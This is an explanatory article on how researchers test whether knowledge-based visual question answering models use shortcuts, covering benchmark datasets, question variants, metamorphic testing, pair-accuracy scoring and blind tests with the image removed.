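# Testing whether knowledge-based visual question answering relies on shortcuts

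## What knowledge-based visual question answering asks of a model

Knowledge-based visual question answering (KB-VQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which a model answers a question about an image, and the answer depends on both what the image shows and a fact it does not show. It extends ordinary visual question answering (VQA), in which the image usually provides enough information. For example, counting the giraffes in a photograph requires knowing only what giraffes look like. Researchers use KB-VQA datasets to measure whether a model can combine visual information with outside knowledge, but a model can often answer correctly without combining the two.

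*FVQA 2.0* (Lin, Wang and Byrne, 2023) gives a typical question: "Which thing in the image can be used for scooping food?" The answer is "spoon", and the supporting fact is the triple (spoon, UsedFor, scooping food). A triple is a three-part statement of the kind held in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

Suppose the photograph shows a table with a bowl, a fork and a spoon, and the model is asked which object is used to scoop food. It has to recognise the three objects, then recall or look up what each is for. If it only recognises them, it can't choose among the three. Knowing which utensils scoop food isn't enough either, because ladles and ice-cream scoops also do, and the model can't tell from the question alone which utensil is on the table.

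An early system by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *FVQA*, carried out the two steps separately. Object detectors listed what was in the image. A classifier then used the question to predict which relation it concerned (UsedFor, for the spoon question) and whether the answer would be a thing in the image or something on the knowledge-base side of the fact. The program fetched every matching fact about the detected objects and compared the other half of each fact with the keywords of the question. The score was the number of words the two shared, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For the spoon question, "scooping food" appears in both, so the program returns the object at the other end of the triple. The system answered 56.91% of test questions correctly.

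Today a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input and produces text, usually does all this at once. If it answers "spoon", the answer doesn't show whether the model found a spoon in the picture. Researchers can still test the steps separately. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) has 1,257 pairs of questions, each pair about a single image. One question asks what the image shows, and the other asks for a fact about it. A model that fails to identify the subject but still gets the fact right has probably found the fact some other way. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the names of the relevant people or things, and accuracy rose by about 39% on questions that depend on recognising someone or something in the image. The models already had many of the facts but had not identified who or what was in the image.

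### Where the fact comes from

A model can store a fact in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or retrieve the fact from a database when asked a question. In the first case, the model learns from its training data that spoons scoop food. In the second, a search program finds a document or triple about spoons and passes it to the model along with the question.

*Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tests models with and without a knowledge base. Under its "No-KB" protocol, a model receives only the image and the question and must rely on its weights. Under "With-KB", a system first identifies the subject of the image, then either reads the Wikipedia article about it or prompts a language model about it by name. Systems with the knowledge base did better overall, but models relying on their weights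 did better on coarse questions, such as which continent a building stands on, where roughly recognizing the building is enough.

How much retrieval helps depends on whether it finds the right document. *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) tested PaLI, a strong VLM of the time, which answered 13.0% of the questions correctly using only the knowledge in its weights. On the questions that need a single article, a system reached 87.0% with perfect retrieval but only 48.8% with a real image search engine. Those models are old, but a gap persists. On the more visually demanding questions of Ma and colleagues, the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57.1% without outside help, while accuracy passed 90% when the researchers provided the exact evidence.

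Retrieval also makes an answer easier to check than one drawn from the model's weights, because it leaves a document to inspect. But finding the right document doesn't prove that the system used the question, since the search program may have matched the picture alone.

### The datasets

Research on shortcuts repeatedly uses six datasets. The questions in three of them mostly require commonsense knowledge about ordinary things, and those in the other three require encyclopedic facts about particular people, places, species or products.

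Wang and colleagues built their system for FVQA (fact-based VQA), a dataset that uses commonsense facts about everyday objects, scenes and actions. Thirty-eight volunteers each chose something visible in an image, chose a fact about it from one of three knowledge bases (DBpedia, ConceptNet and WebChild), and then wrote a question that needed both. They produced 5,826 questions on 2,190 images. Every question therefore comes with a known fact triple, which makes it easier to alter the question in a controlled way. The answer to 4,831 of the questions is the visible thing itself.

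Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) built *OK-VQA* without a fixed list of facts, asking crowd workers for questions that needed outside knowledge and would fool a "smart robot". They kept 14,055 of the 86,700 questions submitted, dropping some because their answers came up too often, such as "winter" for questions about the season in snowy pictures. The questions cover ten subjects, from cooking to history, but the knowledge they need is rarely obscure. Chen and colleagues found that people could answer 70.8% of a sample of 500 without a search engine.

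A-OKVQA, the successor to OK-VQA, has 24,903 questions. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues wanted it to require more reasoning and less simple lookup. Most of the questions call for common sense about people or for visual knowledge, such as knowing that muted colours are associated with the 1950s. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and the researchers threw out any that a simple VQA model answered correctly.

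The questions in ViQuAE are about named entities, such as particular people, landmarks and products. Lerner, Ferret and colleagues (2022) made the dataset's 3,700 questions with a partly automatic procedure, described in *ViQuAE, a Dataset for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering about Named Entities*. They started from TriviaQA, a collection of text-only trivia questions, and replaced the name in each question with a picture of the entity, though the remaining text can still reveal the name.

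The questions in InfoSeek, the dataset of Chen and colleagues, are about details that few people know, such as who designed the church in a photograph. People wrote 8,900 of the questions, and the other 1.3 million come from templates. Annotators wrote one or two template questions for each of 300 relations in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and a program filled in a general word such as "car" for the subject. The answers therefore come from Wikidata while the documents for retrieval come from Wikipedia, and the two do not always agree. In *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) ran a first automated pass and found no support in the supplied documents for about 22% of InfoSeek's answers, compared with about 1% for Encyclopedic-VQA.

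Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA), from Mensink and colleagues, covers species and landmarks, with 221,000 question-answer pairs and about a million combinations of image, question and answer. It includes two-hop questions, which chain two facts from different articles. Some questions come from hand-written templates. A model generated most of the others from Wikipedia sections, and annotators checked them. A language model then replaced each name with a general word, so a question about where the Église Saint-Cannat stands became one about "this church". This replacement does not always make the image necessary. *Cross-modal Retrieval for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Lerner, Ferret and Guinaudeau, 2024) cites a question that asks which republic celebrated Vendémiaire, a month of the French revolutionary calendar. The image shows a tree, which hardly matters to the answer.

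### Four ways to "spoon"

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer that skips a step the question was meant to test. At least four kinds of shortcut could produce "spoon", and all four receive full marks on the original photograph.

The simplest shortcut is the question prior, the tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question's wording, whatever the image shows. If "scooping food" mostly went with "spoon" in training, a model can answer "spoon" without using the image, and it will also answer "spoon" when the table holds only a ladle.

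A knowledge-recall shortcut produces the same mistake for a different reason. The model has learned that spoons are for scooping food, and it answers from that fact instead of reading the image. Rewording the question can distinguish this shortcut from a habit tied to the words "scooping food". If the question asks what would get soup from a pot to a mouth, the habit may no longer apply, but the knowledge still leads to "spoon". Nobody can tell the two shortcuts apart from a single question, and many experiments cannot distinguish them either.

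A visual shortcut, by contrast, ignores the question. If a spoon is the largest object in the picture, a model that always names the largest object will be right when the answer is "spoon", but it will give the same answer when asked which object can cut bread. A retrieval system may match a close-up of a spoon to an article about spoons before it uses the question. Ma and colleagues' audit found this weakness in InfoSeek and E-VQA, where an image usually has one dominant subject.

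A model can also take a shortcut that combines question words with visible objects. Suppose that in the training data, the answer was nearly always "spoon" when the question contained the word "food" and the picture showed a bowl. A model that learned this pattern uses both inputs, so it would fail without the image, and a test that removes the image might not reveal the shortcut. But the pattern doesn't depend on whether the picture shows a spoon, so the model would still answer "spoon" if the object beside the bowl were a ladle.

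Stored knowledge is a shortcut only when it replaces reading the image. A model that detects the bowl, the fork and the spoon, uses its stored knowledge of what spoons are for and answers "spoon" has done the task correctly. Under a No-KB protocol, it has no other source for that knowledge.

### Counting shortcuts in VQA v2

Researchers had worried about question priors in ordinary VQA for years before anyone counted the shortcuts that combine question words with image content. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, counted them in VQA v2, a popular dataset of 1.1 million questions on about 200,000 photographs. They reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer. They then used a data-mining algorithm to find sets of words and objects that often appeared with the same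 answer. Each set became a rule, for example "what" + "sport" + a visible racket → "tennis". They kept a rule if its conditions matched at least about eight training examples and its answer was right for at least 30% of them.

The search found about 1.12 million rules. Roughly 50,000 used only question words, 77,000 used only visible objects, and 1 million combined the two. Many rules are near-copies that differ by one added or missing word, so these totals exaggerate the variety. When several rules fitted an example, the most reliable one was a combined rule 91.8% of the time, which is a better measure of how widely the combined rules apply. The tennis rule was right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it matched and was just as accurate on new ones.

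A rule may work even if no model follows it, so Dancette and colleagues tested existing models on the validation examples where the rules give a wrong answer. In one example, the photograph includes a racket, but the question is about the sports field in the background, which is for soccer. Two models that used the image answered "tennis", while a model that saw only the question answered "baseball". The answer "tennis" depended on the racket, so a question prior alone cannot explain it. Accuracy dropped markedly across the full set of counterexamples, and most techniques for reducing bias helped little.

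This is partly because researchers had mostly judged those techniques on one benchmark, VQA-CP v2, which rearranges VQA v2 so that answers common for a type of question in training become rare in the test. A method could do well by avoiding the frequent training answer, without understanding the picture any better. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) replaced the single shifted test with nine, in a benchmark called VQA-VS. Four of the tests concern patterns in the question, two concern visible objects, and three concern mixtures of the two.

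To build each test they grouped examples that shared a cue, say the keyword "banana", and measured how lopsided the answers in the group were. The measure was normalised entropy,

$$\hat{e} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{m} p(a_m)\log p(a_m),$$

where $p(a_m)$ is the share of the group with answer $a_m$ and $M$ is the number of different answers. It equals 1 when all answers are equally common. From groups below 0.9 they took the examples with the rarer answers, which are the ones where following the cue goes wrong. An ordinary test set with unshifted answers served for comparison. LMH, a debiasing method with good results on VQA-CP v2, improved on its base model in only a few of the nine tests. A gain against one shortcut is therefore weak evidence about the others.

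Both studies could mine the training set for suspicious regularities because their models had learned the task from one dataset. Current VLMs also bring knowledge from pretraining, the much broader training that comes before any particular task. PaLI's pretraining used a billion image-text pairs. After further training on InfoSeek, its larger successor PaLI-X answered 20.8% of the template-made questions about subjects that Chen and colleagues had kept out of that further training, so it must have learned at least some of those facts earlier. Counting word-and-object patterns in InfoSeek would miss any shortcuts the model learned along with those facts. With such models, it is more informative to change the item itself, for example by replacing the spoon on the table with a ladle, and see whether the answer to the same question changes.

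## How a question variant is built, checked and scored

An item consists of an image, a question and an answer. A question variant is derived from an existing item by a stated rule that fixes whether and how the correct answer should change. The variant can have a new image but keep the question's wording, as when a ladle replaces the spoon on the table.

To build this variant, a researcher starts with an item whose photograph shows a spoon, whose question has one right answer, and whose supporting fact is true. The researcher then replaces the spoon with a ladle and leaves the bowl and the fork unchanged. The expected answer becomes "ladle", because ladles also scoop food and nothing else on the table does. A person or a program checks that the new object looks like a ladle and that the question still has one right answer. The model then answers both the original item and the variant, and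 the researcher compares each answer with the expected one.

Changing only one thing makes the result easier to interpret. If the edit had also darkened the photograph and reworded the question, any of the three changes could have caused a wrong answer. But testing changes one at a time can miss failures that appear only when changes are combined. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) degraded images and misspelt questions separately and then together, using 1,500 questions, a third of them from OK-VQA. For two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed under all 40 separate changes failed under at least one of 400 combinations, although fewer than 0.6% of those combined tests failed. Automatic edits also sometimes do nothing, such as when a program that adds typing errors finds no word it may alter. Of the 661,500 inputs Wan and Wang planned for each model, only 384,069 were distinct.

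### Keeping the answer or changing it

Rewording the spoon question leaves the answer as "spoon", so it can show that a model relies on the original wording, but not that it uses a knowledge-recall shortcut. Detecting that shortcut requires a variant with a different answer, such as "ladle".

Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, built a test suite for ordinary VQA that has both types. They call a test an invariance test if the answer should stay the same and a directional expectation test if it should change. The suite has four invariance tests:

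- rewording the question
- reversing the order of the options, as in "a van or a truck"
- replacing a word with a broader or narrower one
- blurring, masking or cropping away the parts of the image that don't matter

The two directional tests add a negation ("Are there no apples in this picture?") or replace an adjective with its opposite. A program produced more than 190,000 pairs by filling in nearly 200 templates.

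The rule used to build a variant has to be logically valid. If a picture shows a green jacket, it also shows green clothes, so the answer "yes" stays correct when "jacket" is replaced with "clothes". The answer "no" may become wrong, because a picture without a green jacket might show green trousers. For questions with the answer "no", Jimenez and colleagues instead replaced the broader word with a narrower one, because a picture with no jogging person has no jogging woman either.

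In KB-VQA, a researcher can also keep the image and change the fact. If the question about the table becomes "Which thing can be used for spearing food?", the answer changes to "fork". This can catch a model that always names the largest object, whereas the ladle variant would miss that model if the ladle were the largest object.

### Computing the new answer from a scene graph

Writing variants by hand is slow, and much of the work is finding the new answer. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to compute that answer. A contrast set is a group of test items that differ minimally from an original item but have different right answers. The paper uses GQA, a VQA dataset in which each photograph comes with a scene graph that lists the objects in it, their attributes and the relations between them.

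One photograph shows a zebra, a puddle and a fence, and the original question is "Is there a fence near the puddle?" The program matches the question to the template "Is there X near the Y?" and finds both objects in the scene graph. It then picks "wall" to replace "fence" and confirms that the graph has no wall. The new question is "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and its answer is "no". If the program can't find a suitable replacement, it makes no variant. Six templates covered about 29,000 validation questions, 22% of the total.

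LXMERT, one of the best public GQA models at the time, fell from 83.9% on the original questions to 67.2% on the variants. An older model, MAC, fell from 64.9% to 51.5%.

These computed answers are only as reliable as the scene graphs. Bitton and colleagues had crowd workers answer 553 original questions and 553 variants without telling them which was which. The workers got 76.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the variants right, and most of the difference came from errors in the scene graphs, such as a visible object missing from the graph. LXMERT's accuracy fell by nearly 17 points, compared with about 4 for the workers, so faulty answers probably account for only a small part of the model's drop.

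Models can also learn the templates. After Bitton and colleagues added 80,000 such questions to the training data, LXMERT reached 77.2% on the variants. Jimenez and colleagues found a similar result with their own templates. The models may have improved at the underlying skill or only at this style of question, so a high score is weaker evidence of that skill when the training data contained variants of the same form.

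For KB-VQA, the program needs more than a scene graph. The graph can show that there is a ladle on the table, but the fact that ladles scoop food has to come from another source.

### Testing without an answer key

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer to either item. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and metamorphic testing is a way around it. The tester checks a relation that should hold between outputs instead of checking each output. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for 7 and −7. If it doesn't, the tester knows it has a bug without needing to know the square of 7.

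Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define such a relation as an implication,

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)),$$

where $x_1$ is the source input, $x_2$ is the follow-up input made from it, and $f$ is the system under test. If the relation $R_i$ holds between the inputs, $R_o$ should hold between the outputs. For a reworded spoon question, $R_i$ is "the second question means the same as the first" and $R_o$ is "the two answers mean the same". Testers also use the method on images. One test in the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) changed the colour, shape, font or position of the marks that point out an object to a model, and these superficial changes could shift accuracy a lot.

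Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests of 36 relations on three language models, using only text. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. But when the researchers checked 967 of the violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. They sampled the relations evenly, so 62% isn't the share among all violations. The most common cause of a false alarm was a bad transformation. For example, one relation adds a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% arose because the program treated "unknown" and another way of saying it as different answers.

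### Scoring the pairs

Most KB-VQA variants do have known answers, which allows stricter scoring. Take $K$ pairs. In pair $i$, the right answers to the original and the variant are $a_i$ and $a'_i$, and the model's answers are $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a'_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on the originals and on the variants is

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i], \qquad A' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat a'_i = a'_i],$$

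and the accuracy drop is $A - A'$. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right:

$$P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i \text{ and } \hat a'_i = a'_i].$$

Jimenez and colleagues call this comprehensive accuracy. Conditional accuracy, $P/A$, is how often the model gets the variant right when it got the original right.

The accuracy drop can hide a great deal. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 pairs:

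| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 70 |
| Only the original right | 30 | 10 |
| Only the variant right | 20 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy on originals | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on variants | 70% | 70% |
| Pair accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Conditional accuracy | 62.5% | 87.5% |

Both models dropped by 10 points. Model B handled most of the changes but failed on 10 variants after getting the original right. Model A failed on 30 such variants, but it also got 20 variants right after missing the original, which offset most of the losses.

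These two models are the extremes for 80% and 70%. Pair accuracy can't be higher than the lower of the two accuracies, which is 70%. It can't be lower than 50% either, because the model makes 20 mistakes on originals and 30 on variants, and these can spoil at most 50 pairs. In general,

$$\max(0,\; A + A' - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(A, A').$$

If success on the original told us nothing about success on the variant, pair accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

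Conditional accuracy has two weaknesses. It counts lucky guesses on the original questions as knowledge, so a model that guesses among four options will have a conditional accuracy of about 25% without using any shortcut. Each model is also scored only on the questions it originally answered correctly, and one model's set may be easier than another's. To compare how well four models withstood separate changes to the image or the question, Wan and Wang used only the 469 questions that all four had answered correctly before any change.

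Researchers also extend pair accuracy to larger groups, in which the model must get every item right. In the GQA contrast sets, LXMERT scored 63.4% with one variant per question and 46.1% with up to five, while its accuracy on the variants barely changed. These scores are comparable only if the groups are the same size.

#### Self-consistency

Self-consistency, another measure in CARETS, doesn't depend on which answers are right. It is the share of pairs with matching answers on an invariance test, and the share with different answers on a directional test. LXMERT's results on the negation test show why all three measures are useful. Its accuracy was about 52%, which looks like guessing on yes/no questions. Random guessing would also give a self-consistency of 50% and a pair accuracy of 25%, but LXMERT's self-consistency was 28% and its pair accuracy 17%. It usually gave the same answer to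 both questions in a pair, such as "Are there any apples?" and "Are there no apples?", so it got exactly one of them right. In 11% of pairs it changed its answer, as it should, but still got at least one wrong.

#### The prior-following rate

None of these measures records which wrong answer the model gave. If it calls the ladle a fork, it may simply have misread the picture, but "spoon" suggests that it followed the usual association. For variants that contradict the usual answer, let $b_i$ be that usual answer, with $b_i \ne a'_i$. The prior-following rate is

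$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\hat a'_i = b_i].$$

Suppose Model B answers 30 of 100 variants wrong, and 24 of those wrong answers are the usual answer. Its prior-following rate, taken over all variants, is 24%. Dividing by only the wrong answers would give 80%, so the rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The rate also depends on whether the usual answer, $b_i$, is defined as the answer to the original item, the most common answer to that question in the training data, or the answer the model gives without an image. The measure adds no information for yes/no questions, because only one wrong answer is possible.

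### Why a model that sees only the question scores zero

Suppose a model ignores the image and always gives the same answer to the same question. Its answer is then a function of the question alone, $f(q)$. If the original and the variant use the same question $q$ with different images, and the right answers $a$ and $a'$ differ, then getting both right would require

$$f(q) = a \quad\text{and}\quad f(q) = a',$$

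which is impossible because $a \ne a'$. The model fails every such pair, and its pair accuracy is zero. Its ordinary accuracy can still be as high as 50%, since it can get one item right in each pair.

Each test in *NaturalBench* (2024) has two images and two questions. Under its "question accuracy" measure, a model earns a point only if it answers a question correctly for both images. Models scored poorly mainly because they chose the same answer whichever image they saw. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) builds similar sets of two images and two questions from an older benchmark, so that each question is true of one image and false of the other.

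The proof depends on the question staying the same. In the GQA contrast sets the wording changes, so a model without the image can answer "yes" about the fence and "no" about the wall and get both right. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic. A model that answers at random, giving $a$ with probability $p$ and $a'$ with probability $p'$, gets both right with probability $pp'$, which is at most 25%. The grader also mustn't accept the same answer for both items, as it would if "utensil" counted as correct for the spoon and the ladle.

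The same argument applies to the shortcut that combines the word "food" with a visible bowl. If the edit leaves the bowl in place, both items contain everything the shortcut depends on, so a model that relies on it gives the same answer to both and fails the pair. If the edit also removed the bowl, this failure would no longer be guaranteed, which is another reason to change only the spoon.

A pair accuracy above zero is weaker evidence, because it shows only that something in the image affected a deterministic model's answer. This could be the ladle's long handle or even a trace left by the editing software.

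### Consistent and wrong

An invariance test without an answer key can't distinguish a model that answers correctly from one that repeats the same mistake. In about 27% of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the model passed but its answer to the source input was marked wrong. These cases make up roughly a third of all the tests the models passed, though they include some right answers that didn't match the dataset's single label.

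Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which mistakes escape a given test. They studied chart reading instead of KB-VQA because a program can redraw a chart from altered data and compute how the answer should change. Suppose a model reads every bar as 10 units too high. Redrawing the chart in new colours won't expose this error, because the model repeats it, but doubling the data will. If the true value is $a$, the model reports $a + 10$ for the original chart and $2a + 10$ for the edited one, whereas consistency requires the second answer to be twice the first, or $2a + 20$. The mismatch reveals the error even if the tester doesn't know $a$.

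A model that reads every bar at half its height passes the doubling test, since its answer doubles as it should. Adding 10 units to each bar exposes it, because its answer rises by only 5. In general, if the mistake turns the right answer $a$ into $e(a)$ and the edit turns the right answer into $\varphi(a)$, the mistake escapes exactly when

$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a)).$$

In an invariance test the right answer doesn't change, so $\varphi(a) = a$ and the equation always holds. Every mistake repeated in both versions therefore goes undetected.

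Khanbayov and Kurban tested this on synthetic charts. Of 900 answers from their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 97 were wrong but stayed the same when the charts were redrawn. Testing with edits that changed the data flagged 53.6% of these 97, but also 14% of the right answers. Checking for agreement across redrawings flagged none of the 97, because the researchers had selected them for that agreement.

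Answer-changing edits can also miss errors. Swapping two labels on a chart won't catch a model that consistently confuses those two labels. On 150 charts with six categories, swapping a pair of labels flagged 8 cases, while rotating all six flagged 66. The equivalent in KB-VQA would be a model that calls spoons ladles and ladles spoons. Its answer changes when the image does, so it passes any test that requires only a different answer, but it gets zero for the pair when scored against an answer key.

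Agreement is also a poor training target. In an earlier paper, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban found that agreement across redrawings carried some information about correctness. But when they trained a model on its own most common answers, its answers agreed more with each other and were correct less often.

### When the question is at fault

All these scores depend on the expected answers being right. If they aren't, a model that does the task properly loses marks, and its result looks the same as that of a model taking a shortcut. For example, Ma and colleagues first flagged roughly 22% of InfoSeek answers as unsupported. A system that must answer from the supplied documents can get those questions right only by luck, however well it searches.

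Vague questions are even more common. The audit classed 47% of InfoSeek's questions and 59% of E-VQA's as ambiguous. "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or width. "When is the mating period of this bird?" could be answered with a season, a pair of months or an age, but the dataset accepts only one. Question templates cause much of this ambiguity by leaving out the detail that would show which answer is intended.

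Ma and colleagues repaired both datasets in four stages:

1. Two language models read the article about the subject of each InfoSeek question, section by section, and judged whether it supported, contradicted or lacked the answer. An item was dropped only if both found no support. For E-VQA, the check used the passage that came with the question.
2. Where the article contradicted the answer, a model replaced the answer with the value in the article. The weight of a McLaren car went from 1,302 kg to 1,301 kg. If the article gave no usable value, the item was dropped.
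3. Ambiguous questions got the missing detail with as few new words as possible, such as "Which season during the year is the mating period?"
4. A last check confirmed that the new question didn't give the answer away, that the evidence still supported the answer, and that no other answer fitted.

This kept 58,285 of 71,335 InfoSeek items and all 4,750 E-VQA questions. Two annotators then answered samples of the repaired questions using the correct evidence, and got 91.5% right on InfoSeek and 92.9% on E-VQA. Some faults remained. For example, the expected answer to when the Nuremberg Palace of Justice opened is 1916, but the evidence gives that only as the year construction ended.

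The repair reversed the ranking of two systems, ReflectiVA and IBA. Ma and colleagues tested several systems on 1,924 InfoSeek questions before and after the repair, using the same images, models and retrieval settings. ReflectiVA trains a model to judge the relevance of retrieved passages and combines the ones it accepts, while IBA identifies the subject of the image and then picks the single best passage. Before the repair, ReflectiVA scored 37.3% and IBA 34.5%. After the repair, ReflectiVA scored 38.1% and IBA 42.4%.

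Most of the improvement seems to come from clearer questions. EchoSight, another system that picks one passage, chose a passage about the right subject for 353 questions in which only the wording had changed, and its accuracy on them rose from 60.1% to 75.1%. On 70 questions where only the answer had changed, its accuracy stayed at about 44%. Before the repair, a reader of the scores would have blamed the system for errors caused by vague wording.

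The reversal calls for caution, because three of the audit's five authors also developed IBA, and ReflectiVA's original lead was only about 54 questions. The new wording may also favor systems like IBA and EchoSight, which choose a passage by comparing it with the question, because a more specific question is easier to match. Whichever system comes out ahead, source questions need checking before anyone edits them, because a variant made from a vague question will usually be vague too.

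### Other reasons a variant may be harder

Even a valid variant can lower a model's score for reasons that have nothing to do with shortcuts.

**Difficulty.** If an edit replaces a spoon with a ladle, the model may fail because the ladle is harder to recognise. An edit can also make the task easier, which would hide failures. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to keep their edited charts as difficult as the originals, but models scored 6.9 to 12.5 points higher on charts with the tallest bar removed. A researcher can check for a change in difficulty by asking the model to name the utensil in each picture, or by replacing the spoon with a different spoon, which alters the picture about as much without changing the answer.

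A model may do worse on rare answers even when it uses the image, and "ladle" is a less common answer than "spoon". Running some pairs in reverse, from ladle to spoon, would help separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the answer. Yes/no questions have a similar problem. Every object in a scene graph is present in the picture, so questions about whether those objects are there all have the answer "yes". Jimenez and colleagues had to add questions about plausible but absent objects to balance the set.

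**Answer format.** On the rewording and reordering tests in CARETS, LXMERT got 74.5% of yes/no questions right but 59.0% of questions that listed answer options. It did better with two options (62.4%) than with three (55.4%), while people scored about 83% on all of these. If a variant turns a yes/no question into a choice between options, the change of format alone could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy.

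Exact matching marks "a soup ladle" wrong when the expected answer is "ladle", so researchers often have a language model judge the answers. Wan and Wang had theirs grade meaning and format separately, which distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one that is too long. Their judge was a Qwen model, as were two of the four models they tested, and a judge may favour answers written in a style like its own.

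Cho and colleagues used the model Hermes 2 to write the more complex variants and then tested it on them. Its own phrasing might be easier for it than for other models, or it might misinterpret a question the same way when writing and answering it. Hermes 2 violated the relations in 21% of tests, more than GPT-4 (14%) or Llama 3 (18%), so it had no obvious advantage, but it may also have been the weakest of the three, which could hide one. Only variants written by a separate model would show whether using Hermes 2 in both roles affected its results.

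Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Cho and colleagues repeated each failed test until it had run ten times, and only 28% of these tests failed every time. Running the original item several times shows how often the answer changes by chance.

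## Removing the image to see what the question gives away

The easiest change to make to a KB-VQA item is to remove the image. For example, a researcher asks a model which thing in the image can be used for scooping food, without sending the image, and checks whether it still answers "spoon". This is a blind test, and blind accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right this way. The test needs no edited images or new answers, so a researcher can run it on a whole dataset.

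### No image, a black image or a wrong image

The researcher can send only the text, replace the photograph with a black or grey rectangle, blur it, mix it with random noise, or swap in a photograph from another item. Models respond differently depending on the method.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open VLMs on three benchmarks, including A-OKVQA, with the image removed, partly blacked out or mixed with noise. Without an image, every model's accuracy fell to near chance. With a damaged image, accuracy fell much less and most models stayed well above chance. A damaged image still contains information. If three-quarters of a table is blacked out, what remains visible may be enough to recognise a kitchen.

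Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option. When the image was three-quarters noise, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of questions and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81%. With no image, both chose it for 0%.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed images without telling the models. The frontier models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. Asking a model to guess can therefore underestimate how much the question gives away. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of the internal activations of two open VLMs, found signs of two processes behind answers given without an image, one in which the model answers from patterns in the text and another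 in which it behaves as if it had a picture.

A wrong image can mislead a model. If the spoon question comes with a photograph of a ladle, a model that correctly identifies the object will answer "ladle" and be marked wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical images. On the benchmark PMC-VQA, the model scored 50% with the right images, 29% with grey rectangles and 25% with images taken at random from other items. On PathVQA the scores were 62%, 48% and 62%, so accuracy fell 14 points with grey rectangles but did not change with the wrong images. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only 100 questions, but they show why a blind score needs a description of what replaced the image.

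### Blind gap and visual gain

A blind accuracy of 50% is what guessing gives on yes/no questions, but it would be remarkable on questions with five options. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, took account of this when they audited four multiple-choice benchmarks about videos of traffic accidents. They defined

$$\text{blind gap} = \text{blind accuracy} - \text{chance},$$
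$$\text{visual gain} = \text{accuracy with video} - \text{blind accuracy}.$$

Ordinary accuracy is then the sum of chance, the blind gap and the visual gain. The averages for four VLMs, in percent and percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind accuracy | Accuracy with video | Blind gap | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.00 | 53.25 | 48.64 | 33.25 | −4.62 |
| VRU-Accident | 25.00 | 46.91 | 62.61 | 21.91 | 15.70 |
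| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.00 | 30.89 | 42.71 | 5.89 | 11.83 |
| AccidentBench | 25.24 | 29.97 | 33.05 | 4.73 | 3.09 |

On MM-AU the models did better without the video. Every item asks "What is the cause of the accident?", and one stock answer is correct 234 times, so a model can do well by preferring familiar phrases. Showing one model more frames, up to 256, lowered its accuracy further.

Chance is harder to define when the answer is free text, as it usually is in KB-VQA. On InfoSeek's template-generated questions, Chen and colleagues scored 0.1% by drawing random answers from the training set, but 3.2% by giving the most common training answer to similarly worded questions. If the blind gap is measured from the second baseline, it covers only what a model gets from the question beyond what this simple guessing rule achieves.

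### OK-VQA and InfoSeek without pictures

In *Select, Substitute, Search*, Jain, Kothyari and colleagues (2021) found that 48.9% of the answers in OK-VQA's test set also occur in its training set. Some overlap is harmless, since "spoon" can be the right answer to two unrelated questions. But the overlap helped the many systems of the time that chose from a fixed list of frequent training answers. Jain and colleagues also found questions that don't need their image, such as "Pigeons are also known as what?"

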